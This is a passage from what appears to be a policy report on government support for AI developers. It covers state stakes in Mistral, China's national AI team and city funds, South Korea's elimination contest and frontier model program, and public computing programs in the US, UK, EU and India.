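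The same year, reports that Apple was discussing buying Mistral alarmed senior officials. The Élysée and the French embassy in Washington asked the company whether the reports were true, and it assured them there had been no talks at the highest level. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion funding round for Mistral. ASML invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11 percent and became the largest shareholder. Bpifrance took part again, alongside American investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

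### Contracts, a record round and a promise of compute

The state was also becoming a customer. Mistral signed a partnership with the national employment agency in early 2025 and a cooperation agreement with the armed forces ministry that March. In December 2025 the ministry notified Mistral of a wider framework agreement, which became public on January 8, 2026. Marchandon reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the agreement lets the forces and related bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models and services. The models run on French infrastructure, and Mistral adapts them with defense data. As with the Pentagon's contracts, we can't tell from the announcement alone how much revenue Mistral will get.

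In August 2026 Mistral began selling, in multi-year units, a gigawatt of computing capacity that it had not yet built. The buyers included ASML and Caisse des Dépôts, the public financial institution that co-owns Bpifrance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). The French state, which holds shares in Mistral through Bpifrance, has therefore also paid for the company's future capacity through Caisse des Dépôts.

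The €3 billion round followed on September 8. Samsung led it with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the fund, which has roughly €5 billion, so that growing technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral called the round the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Samsung and ASML are manufacturers that might use Mistral's models in their own operations, which gives them a reason to invest besides a financial return.

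On December 2, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted eight European companies in Paris. ASML and Mistral promised to develop European computing capacity for training AI models, and Mistral agreed to work with Airbus on aircraft design and with BMW and Siemens on cars. The European Future AI Initiative, a research program announced the same day, is a separate project. Macron said the timelines and budgets were still undecided, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*. Libnanews' *IA industrielle* reports that the joint declaration doesn't break down the investment by company. The pledge is therefore much weaker evidence of future capacity than a signed lease would be.

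The eight companies asked for lighter regulation rather than subsidies, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The European Commission is nevertheless preparing another "technological sovereignty" fund that could take stakes in AI and chip companies.

### How much of Mistral's capital is public

Mistral has not published what each investor contributed, but the known totals limit how much any one of them could have put in. The company raised €105 million in its first round, just under €1 billion (partly debt) in the next two combined, and then €1.7 billion and €3 billion, for a total of about €5.8 billion.

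The investors with clear ties to a state are Bpifrance, the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the first three among the participants in Mistral's September round. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages, makes first investments of €30 million to €300 million, according to EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. Its money is only partly public, since its founding investors include private companies and foundations.

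If the fund invested its maximum and the other three each contributed €100 million over the years, the state-linked total would be €600 million, or about 10 percent of all the money Mistral has raised. If the fund invested €100 million and the others €30 million each, the share would be about 3 percent. These amounts are guesses, but a much higher share is unlikely. ASML put €400 million into the September round, and Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* gave a possible figure of about €1 billion for Samsung. If Samsung invested that much, €1.6 billion of the round would be left for all other investors, including PSG Equity, Advent and BlackRock.

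The state's share of Mistral's ownership could differ from its share of the money invested. Bpifrance bought its first shares when they were far cheaper, so its early investment bought more of the company per euro. Still, €1.6 billion bought only 7.5 percent of Mistral in September. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, alone holds about 11 percent, so it probably has more formal power over Mistral than the French state does.

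### Mistral's distance from the frontier

At the end of October 2026, Mistral's best model scored 33 points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, and at least thirteen developers had models that scored higher.

The gap in compute is wider. Mistral planned to use 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the first phase of Mistral Compute. If each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the total is 45,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had more than twice that total at the end of 2023 and nearly forty times as much at the end of 2025. Lautier points out that the 18,000 figure comes from the original plan and is not a verified count of installed chips.

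Mistral is building more data center capacity. It borrowed $830 million for a site outside Paris and committed €1.2 billion to a project in Sweden, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). At Epoch AI's typical cost for a data center, these sums would together pay for just under 60 megawatts, about 3 percent of the capacity OpenAI was running at the end of 2025. The gigawatt that Mistral has begun to sell would cost about one and a half times the company's valuation, so customers and lenders would have to pay for most of it.

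Mistral's lack of money is a large part of the problem. The €3 billion from its September round would have covered about a month of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. Mistral has raised less in total than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Mistral expects at least €1 billion in revenue in 2026, while Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was about sixty times that. But Moonshot also had far less money than the American leaders and still finished 20 points ahead of Mistral, so money can't be the whole explanation.

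Mistral is therefore a second-tier developer, though by far the strongest in Europe. It probably affects competition most in sales to governments and manufacturers that want to run a model on their own machines and would accept a weaker one to do so. Those sales do little to shorten the lead of Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

This could change. Mensch said in Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet* that Mistral would train "bigger and faster models" and eventually rely entirely on computing capacity it builds itself. He argued that customers want a guarantee of better models in a year, which Mistral can give only if it keeps training its own. A developer could also satisfy those customers while staying several months behind the frontier, which is much cheaper than leading.

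### The criticism of Mistral's closeness to the state

A dozen officials and technology insiders interviewed for the Politico investigation said Mistral owes much of its rise to its privileged relations with Macron. His second term ends in 2027, and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen was leading the polls for the April election. When the moderator at a November 2026 conference called the company something of a personal project of the president's, Mensch replied, "We are not a personal project of Macron," according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). He said Macron had helped Mistral much as the American president promotes American technology, and that support for European AI went beyond party politics.

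Samsung led a €3 billion round seven months before the presidential election, when it must have known that Macron was leaving. Samsung and the other investors evidently didn't think Mistral would collapse without him. A new president could stop making telephone calls and order less under the framework agreement, but Bpifrance would still hold its shares and Mistral would keep the money from every earlier round.

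The more troubling criticism is that a state that owns part of a developer profits when rules cost the developer little, and may find it awkward to enforce them. In 2023, when Bpifrance already owned shares in Mistral, Cédric O lobbied in Brussels for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act, and some legislators accused him of a conflict of interest. Thierry Breton, then the responsible European commissioner, said it was normal for Mistral to lobby but that the company was defending its business and not the general interest. That November, the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models.

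In France's defense, Germany and Italy took the same position without holding any shares in Mistral. Governments want domestic AI companies to grow whether they own them or not, so the stake may have had little effect on France's position. But it does make it harder to trust the French government to be impartial. Lautier supports state backing for a European alternative but wants people to be able to judge Mistral's contracts and results without every criticism counting as an attack on France.

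Other critics think the state has done too little. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called the €655 million for AI that the government announced in June 2026 derisory next to American spending. That sum would pay for about a week of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate. The critics are right that it is too small if France wanted a frontier developer, but a supplier that no foreign government could switch off might need much less money than a frontier developer would.

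### From the national team to many shareholders in China

In November 2017, China's science ministry named the first members of a "national team" for AI and assigned each a field: autonomous driving for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and ten more companies, including Huawei and Xiaomi, followed in 2019. Membership gave the companies official recognition and a role in building shared platforms, but it did not make the state a major shareholder in them.

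Giving each company its own field also kept the members from competing with each other, and in Aghion and colleagues' economic model, a lack of competition weakens the incentive to innovate. General-purpose AI models ended that arrangement because one model can handle speech, images and text. All of the first five members now train such models.

Several of the startups that later overtook most of the national team were founded after the original list was drawn up. Z.ai, long known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019, MiniMax was founded in 2021, and Moonshot and DeepSeek followed in 2023. Public investors have put very different amounts into these companies, as their known funding up to early 2026 shows.

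| Developer | Main private backers | Public investors |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, venture funds | Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai funds |
| StepFun | Tencent, Qiming | Shanghai funds, among others |
| MiniMax | Alibaba, Tencent, the game company miHoYo | A minor role; press reports named Shanghai funds |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan | None with a large known stake |
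| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | None known |

Z.ai relied on the state the most. It had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 and lost almost 3 billion yuan, according to its Hong Kong listing prospectus. In January 2025 the United States put the company on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to it. Over the next six months Z.ai announced about 2.8 billion yuan ($390 million) in funding rounds with investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai. That was about a third of what it raised before listing in January 2026. By July 2026 it was within 10 points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, so state shareholders quite possibly kept a near-frontier developer in business during a bad year.

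MiniMax listed a day after Z.ai. Its prospectus shows that Alibaba was its largest outside shareholder, with nearly 14 percent, and that most of its revenue came from outside mainland China. Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024, which has the best public figure for Moonshot, discloses that Alibaba invested about $800 million for some 36 percent of the company. Alibaba belonged to the national team of 2017, but it was investing its own money.

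DeepSeek did not need money from the state or venture capitalists. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through High-Flyer, which he also founded, from the start until at least the end of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, did more than any other to persuade people abroad that Chinese developers were close behind. Anyone who argues that the Chinese state created the country's frontier developers has to explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot did so well on private money.

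The central government has since put up much more capital. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion). The fund is big enough that it could buy large stakes in several startups, though it can also invest in chips, robots and other parts of the industry.

### Whether local governments multiply firms

Chinese city officials have good reason to want a local AI company, because a successful one brings tax revenue and skilled jobs and helps the careers of the officials who backed it. If every large city supported its own developer, China would have more of them than private investors would pay for. Something similar happened with electric cars, where local support helped keep dozens of weak manufacturers in business.

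The analogy is imperfect because several cities can invest in the same developer. Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai all invested in Z.ai, a Beijing company. City funds commonly ask for a local subsidiary in return, so each of the four cities can gain an AI office without increasing the number of developers. Shanghai's support for StepFun, a local company, is a better example of a city adding a developer. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 from a group that included Shanghai's state investors.

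*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Beraja, Peng and colleagues, compares government and private venture funds in China. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose firms that looked weaker beforehand. Those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen, and private investors tended to invest in them after the government did. This supports the idea that local funds finance firms that private investors would have missed. But the study covers AI companies of every kind, most of which use models or build products around them and never train a frontier model.

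The central government seems to think the duplication has gone too far. In January 2025 it told local governments not to set up investment funds mainly to attract companies. That July, Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Public shareholders have also been unable to keep every company developing frontier models. Baichuan, a Beijing developer, raised 5 billion yuan in 2024 from a group that included state funds of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Within about a year, while the three cities still owned shares, it had stopped trying to reach the frontier and turned mainly to medical AI, where a developer can compete without paying for the largest training runs.

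## South Korea's elimination contest for a national model

South Korea tried down-selection, in which a government funds several teams, drops some at each stage and gives the remaining teams more. This falls between the approach of France, which has put most of its support behind one developer, and that of Chinese cities, which have spread theirs over many. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to end with two. Before the contest was over, the government announced a separate program about nine times as large, which might back a single company.

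### Why a sponsor limits entry

A government that pays for research has trouble writing a contract for it, because it can't see how hard a firm is working and a court can't verify the result. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) showed that a contest with a fixed prize can solve both problems, because the sponsor only has to decide which entry is best. In the paper's model, a firm can pay for one attempt in each period, each attempt produces a result of random quality, and the firm submits its best result at the end. The firm's best strategy is to keep trying until a result exceeds a certain quality, then stop.

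Taylor also found that a sponsor should limit the number of entrants. The more rivals a firm has, the smaller its chance of winning, so the less it is willing to spend on research.

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, extended this reasoning to firms with different research costs. In the simple case where m identical firms compete for a prize P, and a unit of research costs each of them c, each firm does

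z = P(m − 1)/(m²c)

units of research. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, two firms do 25 units each and four firms do 18.75 each. One firm alone does none, because it would win anyway.

Four firms still do more research in total than two, 75 units compared with 50. But the sponsor can get any total from two firms by offering a larger prize, and it can recover part of the prize by charging firms to enter. Suppose the sponsor wants 50 units, and each firm also has a fixed cost of 3 for taking part.

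| Firms | Prize needed | Entry fee each firm will pay | Net cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 22 | 56 |
| 3 | 75 | 5.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 1.2 | 62 |

The sponsor ends up paying for the 50 units of research plus every firm's fixed cost, so each extra firm adds 3 to the bill. Fullerton and McAfee prove that admitting two firms is also cheapest when firms' research costs differ, as long as the weakest entrant's cost relative to the average entrant's doesn't fall as the sponsor admits more firms.

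Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, tested Taylor's model on 103 people in a laboratory. Participants paid for random draws between 0 and 999, and the highest draw in each group won a prize. Individuals often strayed from the best strategy, but average effort and winning results were close to the model's predictions, except in long contests with many players, where people tended to spend too much. Fullerton and colleagues warn that such a contest could bankrupt some of the firms a sponsor depends on.

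The argument for two finalists only partly carries over to AI. A sponsor has to know which two firms are best, and it may need a first round with more firms to find out. Also, in the model, 50 attempts by one firm are equivalent to 25 attempts by each of two firms, but companies with a thousand chips each can't separately do a training run that needs three thousand. Dividing resources therefore does more harm than the model implies.

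### From five teams to three

On August 4, 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI, LG AI Research and the startup Upstage. It asked them to build models that reached at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest global systems. The ministry said dependence on foreign companies exposed the country to data leaks, service outages and price increases. The Dong-A Ilbo reported that the teams would share about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) in support for chips, data and staff. The ministry would judge them every six months and name two finalists by 2027. Some experts thought the money would do more good in specialized AI for manufacturing and healthcare, where Korea had an advantage.

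The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. Teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 from a panel of experts and 25 from users. LG AI Research came first in all three parts and scored 90.2 overall, while the five teams averaged 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI was eliminated because of its score.

Naver Cloud was eliminated because its model broke the contest's independence rule. The ministry required teams to train their models from scratch and to avoid any license that would give an outsider control. Naver had used open-source encoders, the parts of a model that turn video and sound into numbers. Their licenses imposed no restrictions, but the ministry held that Naver should have reset the encoders' weights and retrained them on its own data. The rule promotes independence but somewhat reduces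 performance, because teams have to use chips to rebuild parts they could have had for free.

The ministry had wanted four teams in the second round, so it opened the fourth place to any qualified company. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, an internet company that had missed the original five, all declined. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quoted an industry insider who said many companies saw limited returns for the risk. A startup official said running a large consortium was a heavy burden for a small company, and that Naver's removal had made others wary.

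In Taylor's model, losing costs a company only what it spent on research, but Korean companies also risked their reputations. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, later admitted that elimination had created "a stigma". The place eventually went to Motif Technologies, a startup with a very small research team.

### How Motif led the index and lost

On August 18, 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif after its first round and sent LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage on to the third stage, although Motif had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's detailed results. ("Dokpamo" is the contest's Korean abbreviation.) The table compares them with the averages and gaps in Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

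| Part | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 4.8 |

The Artificial Analysis index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a set of Korean government tests accounted for the other 15. The ministry converted an index score s to contest points with the formula 25 × s/100.

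| Team | Index score | Contest points |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 |

Motif's lead over LG shrank from 16 points to 4. The user evaluation was worth fewer points than the benchmarks, but its scores varied more, so it had more influence on the ranking. Motif scored 2.1 points above average on the benchmarks, 1.7 below average in the expert evaluation and 3.5 below average in the user evaluation.

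The choice of scale also mattered. The world's best model then scored 63 out of 100 on the index, so nobody could earn close to 25 points. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reported that SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points and Upstage with 69.9. The averages imply about 69.3 for LG. If the ministry had given the full 25 points for matching the world's best model, Motif would have had about 72.7 and LG about 73.9, so Motif would still have lost. If it had given 25 points to the best Korean entry, Motif would have had about 79 and LG about 78, so Motif would probably have survived.

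The ministry could reasonably consider more than the index, because it wanted a model that Koreans would use and the index mainly tests English text. Upstage planned to put its model into the web portal Daum and run it on Korean chips, and SK Telecom had supplied a model for defense applications. LG came last on the benchmarks but first with the experts and the general public. Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the tests. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked and found no evidence of this, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?*.

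The result is harder to reconcile with the contest's own target, because the ministry dropped Motif, the team that was closest to it. The target was 95 percent of the leader's score of 63, or almost 60 points. Motif reached 75 percent of the leader's score and LG reached 49 percent. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that month that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

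### The separate frontier program

Each team in the third stage receives about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which the ministry leases for about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. The ministry was already considering a complete overhaul of the contest when it announced these awards. In July, Bae had proposed a frontier model program of more than 3.5 trillion won, and the government's budget plan in September raised the sum to 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion).

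Ryu explained the program at a press conference on October 2. About 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The government would invest in shares so that the public could benefit if the model succeeded, and companies would have to add private money. By late October the ministry had not decided whether to bring Korea's leading developers together in a joint company or let a single existing company lead.

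The ministry mainly argued that the frontier had moved faster than anyone expected. Ryu pointed to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had previewed in April, and said foreign governments had begun to treat AI models as national security assets. The ministry had asked the contestants and outside experts whether more chips under the existing rules would close the gap. They answered that 1,000 chips per team were too few and that the country should concentrate its resources, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aimed instead for a model close to the best Chinese ones.

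The ministry first considered giving the frontier program to the contest's two finalists. According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, Bae told parliament on October 23 that the ministry changed its mind because each finalist would have received 10,000 or more chips instead of 1,000, and people would have accused it of favoritism. It therefore chose an open call and replaced grants with equity. An open call is fairer to Naver, Motif and others outside the contest, but it doesn't make the support less concentrated if one company wins.

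The contest continues alongside the new program. The ministry had planned to name the two finalists by the end of 2026 and now expects to do so in February 2027. It says each finalist will still receive 1,000 chips for 2027, though it may change the form of the support. It is also considering giving the finalists priority in the frontier program, which would restore some of the favoritism the open call is meant to avoid.

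### Objections and the budget vote

Many of the program's critics accept that Korea needs a better model but don't see why it needs two programs to build one. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argued that companies and public bodies would use the frontier model once it existed, leaving little reason to pay for the others. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, quoted in the same article, wanted a clearer goal and warned against paying twice for the same data. Choi also thought that upgrading existing models might be faster than starting again. If those models were foreign, that would be a reason to reconsider the kind of rule that removed Naver.

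Bae defended the government against the charge of duplication by arguing that many industries need cheaper, smaller or more specialized models than a frontier developer would build. This is plausible, since a factory doesn't need the world's best general-purpose model. But the ministry had started the contest to get close to the world's best, so this defense relied on a different purpose.

Politicians were harsher. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the world had changed, because American and Chinese models had already been improving when the contest began. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote. Another lawmaker, Kim Sun-min, complained that the ministry described two separate programs but had sent parliament a combined plan. Korea JoongAng Daily found that the ministry had not settled how it would distribute the chips. Ryu replied that no expert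 could have predicted a year like 2026.

An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, feared that the government would press companies to invest. He estimated that they would contribute 11 trillion won, on top of about 5 trillion from the state, and warned that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become an exclusive privilege for one group. His warning seems justified as long as the ministry has not published selection criteria. 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, similarly complained that companies could not tell what they would gain by taking part.

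President Lee Jae Myung defended the full 4.7 trillion won in his budget speech on November 2, calling the future model "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) lists 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent. This is close enough to the original request that the frontier program probably survived almost intact. But SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* noted that the ministry published only about two pages on its budget after the vote. Those pages don't give a figure for the program.

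The money was due to come through a new Future Fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). The government wanted the fund to invest extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, while the main opposition party preferred to repay debt. In the final deal, parliament created the fund but lowered from 30 to 20 percent the share of its spending that the government can change without approval, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). Ryu planned to open applications as soon as the budget passed, choose the recipients around February and start in March.

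### What the eliminated developers did next

The eliminated companies lost their government chips but did not have to stop training models. NC AI came closest to leaving the field. It said it would focus on AI for particular industries and on physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. Naver accepted its removal and said it would not return to the contest, but it did not say it would give up its own models. Motif said it would keep developing models for the world market.

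Companies that never got into the contest also kept developing AI. KT, a telecommunications company outside the original five, released a new model in November 2026. In August the government had chosen KT, Kakao and SK Telecom to lead three groups building "AI for All", a public service of chatbots and AI agents. The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the groups' services were in final review.

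"AI for All" may keep more Korean developers in business than the contest does. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported that the government had set aside 250 billion won for it in 2027, enough to cover the rental of about 2,000 B200 chips and other costs. At least half of each group's model use must come from its own Korean models, and at least 30 percent from models by other Korean companies. A developer eliminated from the contest can therefore still find a state-funded customer, and if the government enforces these shares, it is also paying for alternative suppliers.

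Private investment in Korean AI startups has become more concentrated. The three largest recipients took 29.6 percent of the money in 2025 and 55.8 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI startup funding boom benefits select few* (2026). Upstage raised a large sum, and its success in the contest may have helped. But the contest can't explain much of the change, because most of the other large recipients named in the article make chips, and investors were moving money toward chips and models in many countries.

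The contest doesn't seem to have reduced the number of Korean companies training general-purpose models by more than one, and it may have increased it. Ryu said that in 2025 chips were very scarce and few Korean companies were trying to build their own models. Motif got its chance because the ministry had a fourth place to fill. LG and SK Telecom could probably have paid for some model development without government help.

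The contest did not change the number of frontier developers. In August, Motif was 16 points behind the leader, just outside a 15-point cut-off, and the other three teams were at least 26 points behind. By December 2, under a newer and harder version of the index, the leader had 66 points, Upstage 14, KT 11, SK Telecom 9 and LG 8, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. That ranking does not include Motif's latest score, and its August score of 47 isn't comparable. KT, which was not in the contest, was ahead of two of the three surviving teams.

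LG may be closer to the leading models than its 8 points suggest. In November it offered free access to an upgraded model, K-EXAONE 2.5, and reported results similar to those of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, on tests in which AI carries out office tasks. However, LG measured these results itself, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a lighter model than DeepSeek's best. On a test of software development, LG's model was about 5 points behind GLM-5.3. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reported that LG wants to reach frontier-level performance by January 2027.

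### Whether dividing the chips held the teams back

Even if one team had received all the chips in the third stage, it would still have been far from the frontier. Those 3,000 B200s are equivalent to about 7,500 H100s, at 2.5 H100s each, while OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. The teams have other chips too, but a gap that large suggests the total was too small, however the ministry divided it.

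Dividing the support could have mattered for a less ambitious goal. Split equally among the original five teams, the $390 million would have come to about $80 million each, less than MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research compute in about a year. A single team with the full amount could have matched Z.ai's $216 million for more than a year, even though some of the money was for data and staff. Backing one team from the start could therefore plausibly have given the ministry a model closer to the best Chinese ones.

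But a government that concentrated its support would have had to choose the right team. In January 2026, after the first round, the obvious choice was LG, which had come first in every part. Seven months later, LG had the lowest index score of the four remaining teams. The highest score belonged to Motif, a startup that was not among the original five and so would have been missed in January.

The second-round results also suggest that the teams needed more than chips. Motif got the best results with a model of 314 billion parameters, while SK Telecom's had 688 billion and LG's had 750 billion. Skill in design and training therefore seems to have made a large difference among teams with similar public support. LG defended its very large model as a necessary step toward the frontier, and its gains since August may partly support that.

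The frontier program would provide much more compute, but Korea would still trail the American leaders. Even if each Vera Rubin chip did the work of ten H100s, 10,000 of them would provide less than 6 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The combined 16 trillion won, about $12 billion, would cover less than four months of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its third-quarter rate. Still, the sum is much more than Mistral has raised in total, and it could be enough to follow the leaders closely, as Moonshot has done.

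A joint company would solve the problem of small, separate training runs, but it would remove the domestic competition that revealed Motif's strength. In the contest model, a firm without a rival has no reason to do research. Tying the payments to the company's results against the best Chinese models could replace some of the lost competitive pressure.

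## Public computing programs open to many teams

In a public computing program, a government pays for computing capacity and lets eligible outsiders apply for time on it. Most applicants are researchers, though several programs also admit startups. South Korea's science ministry, by contrast, gave chips only to the teams in its contest. The stated aim of public programs is usually wider access, but their rules for dividing the time can still favor one developer.

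### How programs divide the time

Programs measure computing time in chip-hours, or GPU-hours, which NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as running time multiplied by the number of chips. For example, ten chips running for 100 hours use 1,000 chip-hours.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) describes the typical procedure for getting computing time from the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program led by the National Science Foundation. A team submits a proposal of up to three pages that states its goal, calculates the computing time it needs and describes its experience. At least two reviewers judge the proposal. A committee that includes every computing supplier then matches successful teams to machines and may change the amount of time they requested. The team has a year to use the time and must make its results openly available, so a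 company that wants to keep its model secret has little reason to apply.

According to Dahan, applications often fail because the team hasn't shown it can work at the scale it requests. This requirement is sensible, because an inexperienced team can waste a lot of computing time, but it favors teams that have already had access to large machines. NAIRR partly offsets this advantage with small start-up projects of up to three months, which let newcomers gain experience before they request more computing time.

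Canada's rules also favor larger projects. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) gives the winners of its computing competition higher priority than other users. To enter, a team must request at least the equivalent of about two H100 chips for a year. The Alliance set this minimum partly to limit how many applications need review. Teams with smaller projects can still use spare capacity, but they wait longer.

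The size of the awards matters even more. Suppose a program has 10 million chip-hours a year and 100 good proposals. Split equally, that gives each team 100,000 hours, or about 11 chips running all year, which is enough for many studies but not for a large model. Split among three teams, it gives each about 3.3 million, enough for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The program has then chosen three developers, even if anyone could apply.

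The IndiaAI Mission offers subsidized chips to many startups and researchers, but in 2025 it also selected Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. That summer, Indian media reported that Sarvam had received most of the chip subsidies granted so far.

### The main programs in 2026

In January 2026 the federally supported machines in NAIRR had about 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, plus many older ones. Companies also donate computing time. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, equal to about 114 chips running for a year. But Dahan listed the offers from Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud services as paused.

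NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. That is about 300 a year. If the projects shared all the H100-class chips equally, each would get about 40,000 chip-hours. The actual average from these chips is probably lower because the machines also serve other users.

In September, the NSF announced a permanent operations center for NAIRR, although Congress has still not established the program in law. The agency also plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional hubs. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that each hub will get $4 million to $12 million over five years for coordination and training, and that its partners must find the computing equipment themselves.

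Britain's AI Research Resource is larger than the American pilot. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. In January 2026 the government announced a £36 million expansion in Cambridge, this time with AMD chips. (The US government has much larger machines at its national laboratories, but researchers mostly apply for those separately.)

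The European Union has 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centers with support staff for companies and researchers. The largest have around 25,000 advanced AI chips, according to slides from the Publications Office of the European Union. A small company can get up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast procedure, enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months. It can apply for more through a fuller review.

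In India's public computing program, users rent chips mostly from private cloud companies. The government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill, which brings the average price below $1 an hour. About 38,000 chips were available at the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000.

| Program | Chips | Terms for users |
|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR pilot | About 1,360 H100-class, plus older chips | Free, by peer review |
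| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel, before the Cambridge expansion | Free, by application |
| EU AI factories | Around 25,000 at each of the largest sites | Free for many researchers and small firms |
| IndiaAI | About 38,000, with 20,000 more planned | Subsidized rental |

These counts don't allow an exact comparison, because the chips differ in speed and some programs share their machines with other users.

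### Europe's planned gigafactories

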